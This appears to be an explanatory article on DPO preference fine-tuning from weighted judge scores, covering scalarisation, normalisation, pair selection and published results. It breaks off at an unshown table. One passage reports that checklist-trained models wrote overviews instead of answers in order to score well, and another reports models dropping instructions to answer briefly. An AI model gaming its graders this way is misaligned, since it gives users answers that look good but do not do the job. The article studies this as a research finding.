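# Preference fine-tuning from weighted multi-criteria scores: how training pairs are built and what the trained model optimises

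## What is preference fine-tuning from scored answers?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers and a label marking which answer is better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. This stage comes after the developer has trained the model to predict text and then to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its effect as largely on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in ability.

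In early systems, people supplied the labels by reading two answers and picking one. Many developers now derive the labels from scores. A judge, usually another language model, grades several answers to the same prompt on several qualities. A formula combines each answer's grades into one score, and the developers pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one for training.

### The pipeline and an example

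The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, so if it is given the same prompt many times, it produces some answers more often than others.

1. Sample several answers to each prompt, often four. If they come from the policy itself and not from other models, the resulting pairs are *on-policy*.
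2. Score every answer on each *criterion*, for instance helpfulness and accuracy.
3. Combine an answer's scores into one number, the *composite score*. The formula for doing so is the *scalarisation rule*, and a weighted sum is the simplest.
4. Select a *chosen* answer and a *rejected* answer. The difference between their composite scores is the *margin*.
5. Train the policy on the pairs.

Suppose a user asks how to prune an old apple tree, and the policy produces four answers. Answer A gives a confident month-by-month plan but gets several facts wrong. B is fairly helpful and fairly accurate. C is correct throughout but leaves the user unsure where to cut, and D is vague and mostly wrong. The developer cares somewhat more about helpfulness than accuracy, so they weight helpfulness at 0.6 and accuracy at 0.4.

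| Answer | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The weighted sum for A is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69. A developer who pairs the best answer with the worst gets A over D, with a margin of 0.31, and discards B and C. A, B and C are *Pareto-optimal* within this group, meaning that no other answer scores higher on one criterion without scoring lower on the other. D is not, because A and B both score higher on helpfulness and accuracy.

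In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite self-defeating explanations of bad events into healthier ones. A language model graded each candidate rewrite from 1 to 5 on four equally weighted criteria: how far it shifted the explanation, whether it avoided catastrophising, how coherent it was, and whether it offered a constructive way of coping. The team paired the best candidate with the worst, dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.5, and trained DeepSeek-R1-8B and Gemma 3-4B on the rest, with no human labels. On the hardest of three tasks, the average coping score rose from 3.00 to 4.14. Some rise was to be expected, because the same criteria were used to build the training pairs. A blind comparison of 100 pairs of outputs provides better evidence. A domain expert and Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of them shown the scoring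 rubric, each preferred the trained models' version in about four out of five cases.

### Why score automatically, and on several criteria?

Money explains much of the move away from human labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment by a strong model costs less than a cent. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a pair of Cantonese reasoning models, Gemini 3.5 Flash graded four answers to each of 60,850 prompts, or about 243,400 judgments per model. At Lambert's prices, a single human comparison per prompt would have cost $60,000 or more for each model, and the automatic grades less than $2,500. The developers collected no human labels because they lacked the resources.

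Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels, which come from a judge model, have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many pairs, but a judge's bias toward long answers does not, because it favours the longer answer in every pair.

One argument for using several criteria is accuracy. *UltraFeedback* (2023), an early dataset of this kind, had GPT-4 grade four answers to each prompt, once with an overall score and once aspect by aspect. UltraRM, a reward model (a network that predicts how good an answer is) trained on this data and other open datasets, gained 4.2 per cent in accuracy from the aspect scores and 3.1 per cent from the overall scores. Part of that difference may arise because GPT-4 saw all four answers side by side when it graded aspects but only one at a time when it gave overall scores.

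The other attraction, probably the stronger one, is control, because weights make a developer's priorities explicit. To give accuracy more importance, a developer can raise its weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and rebuild the pairs from the stored scores, without collecting new judgments. Different criteria can also be scored in different ways. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that grades answers against a checklist written for each prompt, using a small program to verify items where possible. The method then ranks the answers for preference tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

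Some teams don't set the weights themselves. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open Japanese and English models, describes a judge that gives a single score from 1 to 10 covering usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The judge still weights the six criteria in some way, but nobody can see or adjust how.

### The intended objective

A *reward* is a number that expresses how good an answer is, and here it is the composite score. A policy that maximised only this score would always give the top-scoring answer, which developers rarely want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons that also apply to a judge's scores. A learned reward is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and a policy that maximises it without constraint can end up producing a single high-reward answer.

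The usual remedy is to freeze a copy of the starting model, the *reference policy*, and to charge the policy for departing from it. The measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. To compute it, take an answer from the policy, divide the probability that the policy gives it by the probability that the reference policy gives it, take the logarithm, and average over the policy's answers. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. A coefficient β sets the price per unit. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the reference policy, x for a prompt, y for an answer drawn from π, and s for the composite score. The intended objective is then to choose π so as to maximise

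E[ s(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

or, in words, the expected composite score minus the *KL penalty*.

The apple-tree answers show how much β matters. Suppose that they are the only four possible answers and that the reference policy gives each a probability of one quarter. A policy identical to the reference has an average composite score of 0.56 and no penalty. A policy that always answers A scores 0.69, and its KL is log 4, about 1.39. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, which leaves the always-A policy with about 0, far below the reference policy's 0.56. With β = 0.05, the penalty is only 0.07, and the always-A policy comes out ahead at 0.62. For both values of β, the best policy lies between these two, favouring A while still giving the other answers some probability, and it has an exact formula.

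### The DPO loss

Each training pair shows which answer won but not the answers' rewards, so a method that trains on pairs needs an assumption about how rewards relate to wins. The standard assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that one answer beats another is σ(its reward minus the other's), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds. If the composite scores were the rewards, A would beat D with probability σ(0.31), or about 58 per cent.

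A labeller who followed the model exactly would therefore prefer D in 42 comparisons out of 100. Labels drawn at random in this way are *sampled labels*. Selecting by composite score normally produces *hard labels*, under which A always wins.

The older route from comparisons to a trained policy, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward, less the KL penalty. In May 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed how to replace both stages with a single loss on the pairs. Their method is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. With y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

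−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

and training minimises its average over all pairs.

Each fraction in the expression divides an answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, so it is 1 if training has left the probability unchanged and 2 if training has doubled it. The logarithm of this fraction, multiplied by β, is the answer's *implicit reward*, so no separate network is needed to compute it. Subtracting the rejected answer's implicit reward from the chosen answer's gives the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model requires, and σ converts this difference into the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins. The negative logarithm of that probability is the usual classification loss, which falls as the probability rises.

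For the pair A over D, the policy and the reference policy are identical at the start of training, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted probability that A is preferred is one half, and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the policy's probability of A and halves that of D, with β = 0.5 as in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, the implicit rewards become +0.35 and −0.35, the predicted probability rises to two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.41.

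Each training step raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The step is weighted by the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong order, so it is larger when the current prediction is more wrong. In this example, the weight is one half at the start and one third after the change. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting a model's output could degenerate.

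The composite score determines which answers are paired and which one in each pair is preferred. It does not appear in the loss, so plain DPO treats a pair with a score margin of 0.31 exactly like one with a margin of 0.01.

### Why pairs, when a score is already at hand?

A developer could use a composite score directly in reinforcement learning, without building pairs, but reinforcement learning needs fresh answers from the policy throughout training and a score for each one. PPO, for years the standard algorithm, also trains a "critic" model to estimate expected reward, which takes extra memory and computation (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Newer algorithms such as GRPO drop the critic but still sample answers during training. In the basic form of DPO, the judge grades the answers once, before training begins, and the developer can reuse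 the pairs in later runs. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still performs slightly better in controlled comparisons, but that developers widely use DPO because it is simple and quick to experiment with.

An even simpler method is to train the model to imitate the best-scoring answers and ignore the rejected ones. Zhou and colleagues tried this on the same task with the same configuration. Imitation brought small gains on three criteria but lowered coherence by 0.19 points. DPO raised coherence by 0.08 points, and its gains on the other three criteria were three to five times as large as imitation's. The rejected answers therefore contained useful information in this experiment.

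The original DPO experiments of 2023 used models of at most 6 billion parameters. Wider adoption began that October with Zephyr-β, an open chat model, followed by Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 in 2024. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (February 2026) describes DPO as one of the most widely used methods of preference alignment, and Lambert, in the November 2026 edition, recommends that most practitioners start with DPO-style training on synthetic preferences. DPO is now often one of several training stages. *CantoneseLLM v2* used it after supervised fine-tuning had caused the smaller model to largely stop writing out its reasoning, and before reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The DPO stage was meant to repair that fault.

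Their DPO stage restored the reasoning but made the model worse at following instructions to answer briefly. On benchmark questions that told the model to reply with only the letter of its answer, the share of replies that did so fell from 70 per cent before DPO to 10 per cent after. The composite score rewarded length, and the selection rule required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one, but neither rewarded following instructions.

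In the apple-tree pair, A beats D on both criteria, so any positive weights would produce the same label. The developer's weights of 0.6 and 0.4 affected the pair only by making A the chosen answer instead of B or C, which are not used to train the policy. After training on many thousands of such pairs, which answers does a model favour, and are they the ones the developer intended when setting the weights?

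## How are several scores combined into one number?

In the apple-tree example, the developer weighted helpfulness at 0.6 and accuracy at 0.4. With the weights swapped, C would have scored highest instead of A. A weighted sum is the usual way to combine scores, but a developer could also take the lowest score, multiply the scores, or require a minimum on each criterion. Pipelines differ mainly in where the weights come from. A weight's effect can also be very different from what its size suggests.

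### Plain averages

The simplest composite gives every criterion the same weight. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used four aspects: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Later pipelines kept them. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, had GPT-4o rate four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on each aspect, then ranked the answers by their mean rating. This mean can take only 17 values, so two answers can easily tie.

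*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), an October report on open Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, keeps the four aspects but scores them more finely. The judge, Qwen3-235B, gets a separate request for each aspect and may output only a digit from 1 to 5. The aspect's score is the average of the five possible digits, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, rather than the digit it outputs. If the judge puts 60 per cent on 4 and 40 per cent on 5, the score is 4.4. The composite is the mean of the four aspect scores.

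After grading about 6.2 million answers from 24 models, the team found that scores for the different aspects correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. They concluded that the mean was close to a single measure of quality. For a later training stage, in which the judge grades new answers from the model being trained, they scored only helpfulness.

The case for dropping three aspects is weaker than those correlations suggest. The 24 models range from 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, and a very small model tends to do worse on every aspect, as do answers to hard prompts, which pushes the correlations up. When Xu and colleagues removed both effects, using a separate set of 60,829 prompts, the correlations fell to between 0.64 and 0.75. At 0.64, one aspect accounts for only about 41 per cent of the variance in the other. These lower correlations are more relevant than the original ones when all the candidates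 come from one model and answer the same prompt.

The team also tested using each aspect alone to pick the best of several answers. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, all four had an accuracy between 75.8 and 76.1 per cent. But the aspects are not interchangeable, because on the chat questions of another benchmark, RM-Bench, truthfulness reached 83.3 per cent and helpfulness 72.6.

Part of the correlation comes from the wording of the rubrics. The helpfulness rubric in *Apertus 1.5* covers correctness as well as informativeness. The honesty rubric reserves its lowest mark for answers that are confident and entirely wrong, and the truthfulness rubric is directly about errors. One factual mistake can therefore lower three of the four ratings, so an equally weighted average gives accuracy far more than a quarter of the weight.

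### Fixed weights

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had people grade about 21,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then trained a reward model, built on Llama 3 70B, to predict all five grades. To build pairs for DPO they sampled ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts and ranked them by

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

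The team picked these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on the prompts of RewardBench, a test set for reward models. The weights are therefore fitted to that benchmark's definition of a better answer, which may not match a given developer's priorities. Training on the pairs made little difference to a model that had already had one round of DPO. Its score on the chat benchmark MT Bench rose from 8.04 to 8.09, and its length-corrected AlpacaEval score fell from 30.7 to 29.2.

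The formula omits complexity and verbosity, effectively giving them a weight of zero. Wang and colleagues argue that the verbosity grades still help when training the reward model. Longer answers are often better, so a reward model trained only on which answer won can learn to reward length instead of quality. A model that must also predict verbosity separately can better distinguish the two. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) makes the same argument for a larger reward model with the same five outputs, which a developer can again combine in a weighted sum.

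A weight can also be negative. If verbosity has a weight of −0.2, each extra point of verbosity lowers an answer's combined score by 0.2, so a long answer needs higher scores on the other criteria to make up for it. A developer might want this after seeing a problem like the one in *CantoneseLLM v2*, where the composite score rewarded length and the models mostly stopped obeying requests for a one-letter answer. If the penalty were too large, the shortest answer would win even when it left out something the user needed.

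### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights apply the same priorities to a request for a limerick and a question about drug doses. One remedy is to write separate criteria and weights for each prompt. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. Strong models write a checklist for each image and question, giving a weight of 1 to helpful extras and 3 to items that an answer must include to be correct. A judge scores each item 0, 0.5 or 1 three times, and the composite is the weighted sum of the items' median scores.

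On three visual benchmarks, training on pairs built from these scores raised the average of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct from 81.1 to 82.7, while pairs built from a coarser check on outcomes lowered it to 75.8. Yu and colleagues do not divide the weighted sum by the total weight, so scores spread over a wider range when the checklist is long. This doesn't change the ranking of answers to a single prompt, but it could cause trouble because the team also requires a minimum gap between the two scores in a pair, and pairs with long checklists meet that requirement more easily.

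Another remedy is to let a network learn the weights. ArmoRM, the reward model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), scores an answer on 19 objectives taken from eight datasets. A small additional network, the *gate*, computes a weight for each objective from the prompt. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) uses ArmoRM partly because its weights adapt to the prompt. There, ArmoRM's scores guide a search for rewrites that protect privacy.

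If the gate gives helpfulness a weight of w and accuracy a weight of 1 − w, apple-tree answer A scores 0.30 + 0.65w and answer C scores 0.95 − 0.65w. A scores higher when w is above 0.5, and C scores higher when it is below. A gate that set w to 0.55 for one gardening question and 0.45 for the next would reverse the order of two such answers, even though the developer chose neither weight. However, the gate depends only on the prompt, so all candidate answers to one prompt share the same weights, and their composite scores are still ordinary weighted sums.

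### Stated weights and effective weights

Suppose the apple-tree developer gives both criteria a weight of one half. Suppose also that the judge is lenient about accuracy and uses only the top of the scale, so an answer with an accuracy of a gets 0.8 + 0.1a instead. The judge still ranks the four answers in the same order on accuracy, with C highest and D lowest.

| Answer | Composite with original accuracy | Composite with compressed accuracy |
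|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.66 |

A and C tie for first under the original scores, and D is last. Compressing the scores leaves A alone in first and moves C to last. A developer who pairs the best answer with the worst would then train the model to avoid C, the only fully correct answer.

Ranking depends only on differences between composites. The constant 0.8 cancels when one composite is subtracted from another, and the factor of 0.1 shrinks every difference in accuracy to a tenth of its size. The developer gave both criteria a weight of 0.5, but the ranking is the same as if accuracy had kept its original scores and been given a weight of 0.05. A criterion's influence is roughly its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores.

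A criterion has less effect on the combined score than its weight suggests when its grades vary little, as with coherence in *HelpSteer2*. Most answers were coherent. The average grade was 3.64 out of 4, and the standard deviation was 0.65, about half the 1.27 for both helpfulness and correctness. Coherence has 24 per cent of the total weight in the formula, but its share drops to 14 per cent once each weight is multiplied by the standard deviation of its criterion. These standard deviations are for the whole dataset, and the spread among ten answers to one prompt could be quite different.

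Combining reward models from different developers makes the problem much worse. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, compares an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with ArmoRM. The average reward gap between a better and a worse answer was 4 to 10 units for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. If a developer averaged the two rewards, Skywork's reward would determine the result of nearly every comparison.

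Correlation between criteria distorts the weights too. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94 in *HelpSteer2*, so they behave like one criterion with a weight of 1.45 out of a total of 1.9.

### Normalising before adding

The standard correction is to put the criteria on a common scale before adding them. For each criterion, this means taking the scores of all candidates for the prompt, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Every criterion then has the same spread within the group, so the weights apply to comparable numbers.

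For the four apple-tree answers, helpfulness has a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so A's score of 0.95 becomes +1.54. Accuracy has a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so A's 0.30 becomes −0.73. At equal weights, A's composite is the average of the two, 0.41. B gets 0.18, C gets 0.14 and D gets −0.72. The compressed accuracy scores give the same composites, with D again last, because normalising removes both the added 0.8 and the factor of 0.1.

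The new ranking also differs slightly from the original. A and C no longer tie, and B has moved ahead of C. Accuracy originally had slightly more influence because its scores were more spread out than the helpfulness scores, and normalising removed that extra influence.

Normalising within each group can also magnify noise. If four answers score between 0.90 and 0.91 on safety, normalising stretches that difference until it counts as much as a real difference in accuracy. With only two answers, every criterion on which they differ gives the same pair of numbers, one positive and one negative, whatever the size of the gap. The combined score then depends only on which answer does better on each criterion and how much that criterion is weighted. A developer can reduce both problems by dividing by a spread measured over the whole dataset, but the criteria then have less even influence within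 each group.

Normalising scores after adding them doesn't correct an imbalance between criteria. Wang and colleagues standardised their composite before using it in reinforcement learning, which changes its overall scale but leaves the balance as it was. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, also normalises after adding. It samples a group of answers to a prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and normalises the totals within the group. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

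*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) showed that adding rewards before normalising them, as GRPO does, can discard information about how much better one answer is than another. Take two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one answer scores 0 on both rewards and the other scores 1 on just one of them, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second answer scores 1 on both, the advantages are the same. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so the advantages are ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. It then normalises them over the whole training batch to keep them from growing as developers add rewards.

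Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and the format was correct in 80.7 per cent of outputs with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains were smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

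They then trained three models on mathematics, rewarding correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Accuracy before training | With GRPO | With GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO gave higher accuracy than GRPO for all three models, by 6.3 points for the smallest, and left fewer answers over the length limit. All three models were less accurate than before training, but their answers were shorter. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers over the limit fell from 85.6 per cent to 0.2 per cent. On easier test sets, GDPO's lead was smaller, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

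Even after normalisation, the weights gave poor control. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME answers moved by no more than 1.3 percentage points under either algorithm. They argue that the model learns to stay under the limit first at almost any weight, because doing so is far easier than solving a competition problem. Rewarding short answers only when they were also correct worked better: GDPO then reached 57.7 per cent on AIME, above the untrained model's 55.4, while 12.3 per cent of answers ran over the limit.

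Only some of this applies to DPO. Plain DPO ignores the size of the margin between two answers' scores, so it would treat a win on one reward the same as a win on both, even if the composite score distinguished them. Giving the rewards equal spread still matters, because it can change which answer wins.

### A pipeline from end to end

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), which trains with DPO despite its name. RLCF starts from 130,000 real user requests to chatbots. For each request, four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters write answers of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lists the ways an answer could fail. Each possible failure becomes a yes-or-no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100. For a request to make a sentence with "dense", the checklist questions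 are whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75).

In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which apparently satisfied enough checklist items to score well. In response, the team added one universal criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. Under this criterion, a response is scored on whether it addresses the request directly, without off-topic padding, and suits the context.

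Next, the model in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two answers to each request. The 72-billion-parameter judge model grades each answer 25 times on each item, from 0 to 100, and the pipeline averages the grades to reduce noise. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a word is present, the judge also writes that program. A pass counts as 100 and a failure as 0, and the item's score is the average of this result and the judge's average grade.

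The composite score is the average of the item scores, weighted by importance. If containing "dense" has a weight of 100 and grammar has a weight of 75, an answer that scored 100 and 60 on them would get (100 × 100 + 75 × 60) / 175, or about 83. The pipeline then keeps the 40 per cent of pairs with the largest gap on any single item, labels the answer with the higher composite in each pair as chosen, and trains for two passes over the data.

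Grading took about four days on eight H100 processors with 25 grades per item, and less than half as long with 5. The model trained with 5 grades per item did about as well on two of the three instruction-following benchmarks but less consistently on the third.

The study compared RLCF with DPO on pairs built from four other sources of scores. Two came from the same 72-billion-parameter judge, as the average of the four *UltraFeedback* aspects and as a single overall grade. The other two were reward models, ArmoRM and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. InFoBench and IFEval test whether a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers its answers to general requests over another model's.

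| Source of the pairs (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2025) | InFoBench | IFEval average | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 77.3 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| RLCF checklists | 84.1 | 78.6 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Average of four aspects | 80.0 | 74.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Single overall grade | 76.1 | 75.2 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 76.0 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

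Only RLCF improved every benchmark, and every other source lowered IFEval. On FollowBench, a third test of instruction following, RLCF raised the share of answers that met every constraint from 71.4 to 75.3 per cent, while both reward models lowered it.

In general conversation, however, Skywork beat RLCF by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval and narrowly on Arena-Hard. ArmoRM and the averaged aspects also beat RLCF when AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. A checklist drawn from the user's instructions helps most on tests of following instructions, and it probably leaves out some of what makes a general answer pleasant to read.

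The most informative comparison is with a single overall grade, which used the same judge and the same 25 samples but no checklist. It left the model below its starting score on all four benchmarks in the table, so the gains come from the checklist and not from repeated grading. An example from the study, a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, suggests why. One answer was correct and another broke down into fragments of several languages. The judge gave both 100 when it used a single grade, but 95 and 0 when it used the checklist. The quality of the checklist also mattered. When the large model wrote it from the request alone, without seeing flawed answers, the IFEval average was 76.9, below the starting model's. None of these comparisons isolates the importance weights, so equal weights might have worked just as well.

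RLCF keeps the pairs with the largest gap on any single item but labels them by the weighted average of all the items, so the label need not favour the answer that scores higher on that item. Of the six possible pairs of apple-tree answers, a filter of this kind would keep two: C with D, which differ by 0.75 on accuracy, and A with C, which differ by 0.65 on both criteria. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the labels would be C over D, although D is more helpful, and A over C, although C is far more accurate. The filter would discard A with D, even though this pair has the largest difference in weighted average and A is better on both criteria.

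In the pairs that survive such a filter, the label often depends on the weights. A beats C with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, ties at equal weights and loses when the weights are swapped, so a lenient judge or a badly scaled criterion could reverse the preference the model learns. Yu and colleagues guard against this by checking individual criteria as well as the composite gap. Their chosen answer must earn full credit on its essential items, with at most one half-mark, and their rejected answer must fail at least one essential item or get half-marks on two.

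## How are scored answers turned into training pairs?

Once every answer has a composite score, the developer must choose which answers to pair. The apple-tree developer used only one of the six possible pairs, A with D. DPO trains the model only on the chosen pairs, so this choice determines how much of the ranking the model can learn.

### The basic rules

The conventional rule pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which gives one pair per prompt with the largest available margin. Coarse scores often produce ties, which require a separate rule. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes picking one chosen answer at random from those tied for first place and up to two rejected answers from those tied for last.

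Another rule keeps the highest-scoring answer but draws the rejected one at random from the rest. The developers of Zephyr created the common paired version of *UltraFeedback* by applying this rule to the dataset's four graded answers per prompt (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*). In the apple-tree example, A is always the chosen answer, and B, the second best, is as likely to be rejected as D. The average margin falls from 0.31 to 0.18.

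A developer can also use every pair whose scores differ. Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues did this in *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where they trained Llama 2 7B Chat to write feedback for pupils who had got a maths question wrong. They had up to four messages for each wrong answer, one from a teacher and the others from language models, and GPT-4 scored each message from 0 to 1. Four messages with scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 give five pairs, because the two tied messages cannot form one.

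| Rule | Pairs from the apple-tree answers |
|---|---|
| Highest against lowest | A over D |
| Highest against a random other | One of A over B, A over C, A over D |
| Highest against every other | A over B, A over C, A over D |
| Every pair with unequal scores | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D |
| Every pair with a margin of at least 0.10 | A over C, A over D, B over D, C over D |

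Scarlatos and colleagues also built pairs without any scores. They used the teacher's message for one wrong answer as the chosen message, and teachers' messages for other wrong answers to the same question as the rejected ones. The rejected messages contain the right numbers but describe the wrong mistake, so they are hard to tell from good ones. These pairs, together with some messages from unrelated questions, raised the share of feedback that GPT-4 judged correct from 70 to 77 per cent, but the share with an encouraging tone fell from 66 to 57 per cent.

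That shortcut works because a teacher wrote each message for a particular mistake. It is riskier when the developer only assumes that one way of generating answers is worse than another. *CantoneseLLM v2* altered some prompts to produce positive and negative candidates, but concluded that the alteration did not reliably indicate quality and ranked the candidates by measured scores instead.

### Filters

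Most pipelines then discard some of the pairs, usually by requiring a minimum margin, since a small gap may be just noise in the judge's scores. *CantoneseLLM v2* requires a gap of at least 1.0. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which is about turning a model's internal activations into readable text, describes a pipeline that samples eight candidates, pairs the best with the worst, and requires a gap above 0.2. These thresholds are not comparable because each pipeline has its own scale. If the apple-tree developer formed every possible pair but required a margin of 0.20, only A over D and B over D would remain.

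A margin filter also removes prompts that the policy answers equally well, or equally badly, every time, because none of their pairs pass. *Q-Reflector* (2026), for instance, trained a model to assess actions in a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after. It sampled five responses to each example and paired correct verdicts with incorrect ones. The 880 training examples yielded 559 pairs, so at least 321 examples contributed none, either because the responses all agreed or because the example failed some other check.

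*Q-Reflector* removed duplicates before pairing. Suppose the apple-tree policy had also written E, a lightly reworded copy of D with the same score. Using every pair would then give nine pairs instead of six, and six of the nine would reject either D or E. If only the highest-scored answer were paired with the lowest, the copy would just create a tie for last place.

Some filters use criteria other than the composite score. *LLM-jp-4* drops a pair if one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit length bias. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* requires the chosen text to do at least as well as the rejected one on word overlap, even if the chosen text has a higher total reward. A similar rule for accuracy in the apple-tree example would keep only the three pairs in which D is rejected, because the chosen answer is less accurate in the other three.

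Developers often use broken outputs as bad examples. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a collapsed output can be the rejected answer in a pair but never the chosen one. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that read text from images, describes a similar policy. It also reports discarding some pairs in which both answers scored below 800 out of 1,000, because neither gave the model a clear target.

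### How bad should the rejected answer be?

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that sampling more answers per prompt eventually hurt when they paired the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored, even though the best of 200 answers is usually better than the best of five. They sampled answers to *UltraFeedback* prompts, scored them with ArmoRM and trained with DPO. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 23.8 per cent. Training on pairs from five samples per prompt raised this to 45.2 per cent, and 20 samples gave 46.9. The win rate was lower with 60 samples, at 43.0 per cent, and with 400, at 42.0.

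To find out why, the team drew 200 answers per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their scores. They picked seven answers: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. The team built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on each dataset, producing 84 trained models. Two of the four were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The others were the base models Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the team had first fine-tuned on chat data.

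In most cases, the best pairs used the answer scoring two standard deviations above the mean as the preferred answer and the one scoring two below as the rejected answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.18 per cent, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest from five samples, and 5 points higher than doing so with all 200. The worst pairings had small score margins. Pairing the answer two standard deviations above the mean with an answer one standard deviation above it gave 34.63 per cent. No pairing made a model worse than it was before training.

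The gain of 3 points is less certain than the gain of 5. Xiao and colleagues also list an earlier result for ordinary DPO on the same model, taken from the paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO. That result used the highest- and lowest-scored of five samples and was 48.2 per cent, the same as the best of the 21 pairings. The two teams' results for the conventional rule therefore differed by as much as the new pairing gained. The 5-point difference comes from one team using the same pool of answers, so it is better evidence that the lowest-scored answer in a large sample makes a poor rejected answer.

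Another run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 400 samples per prompt, shows how wide the good range is. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

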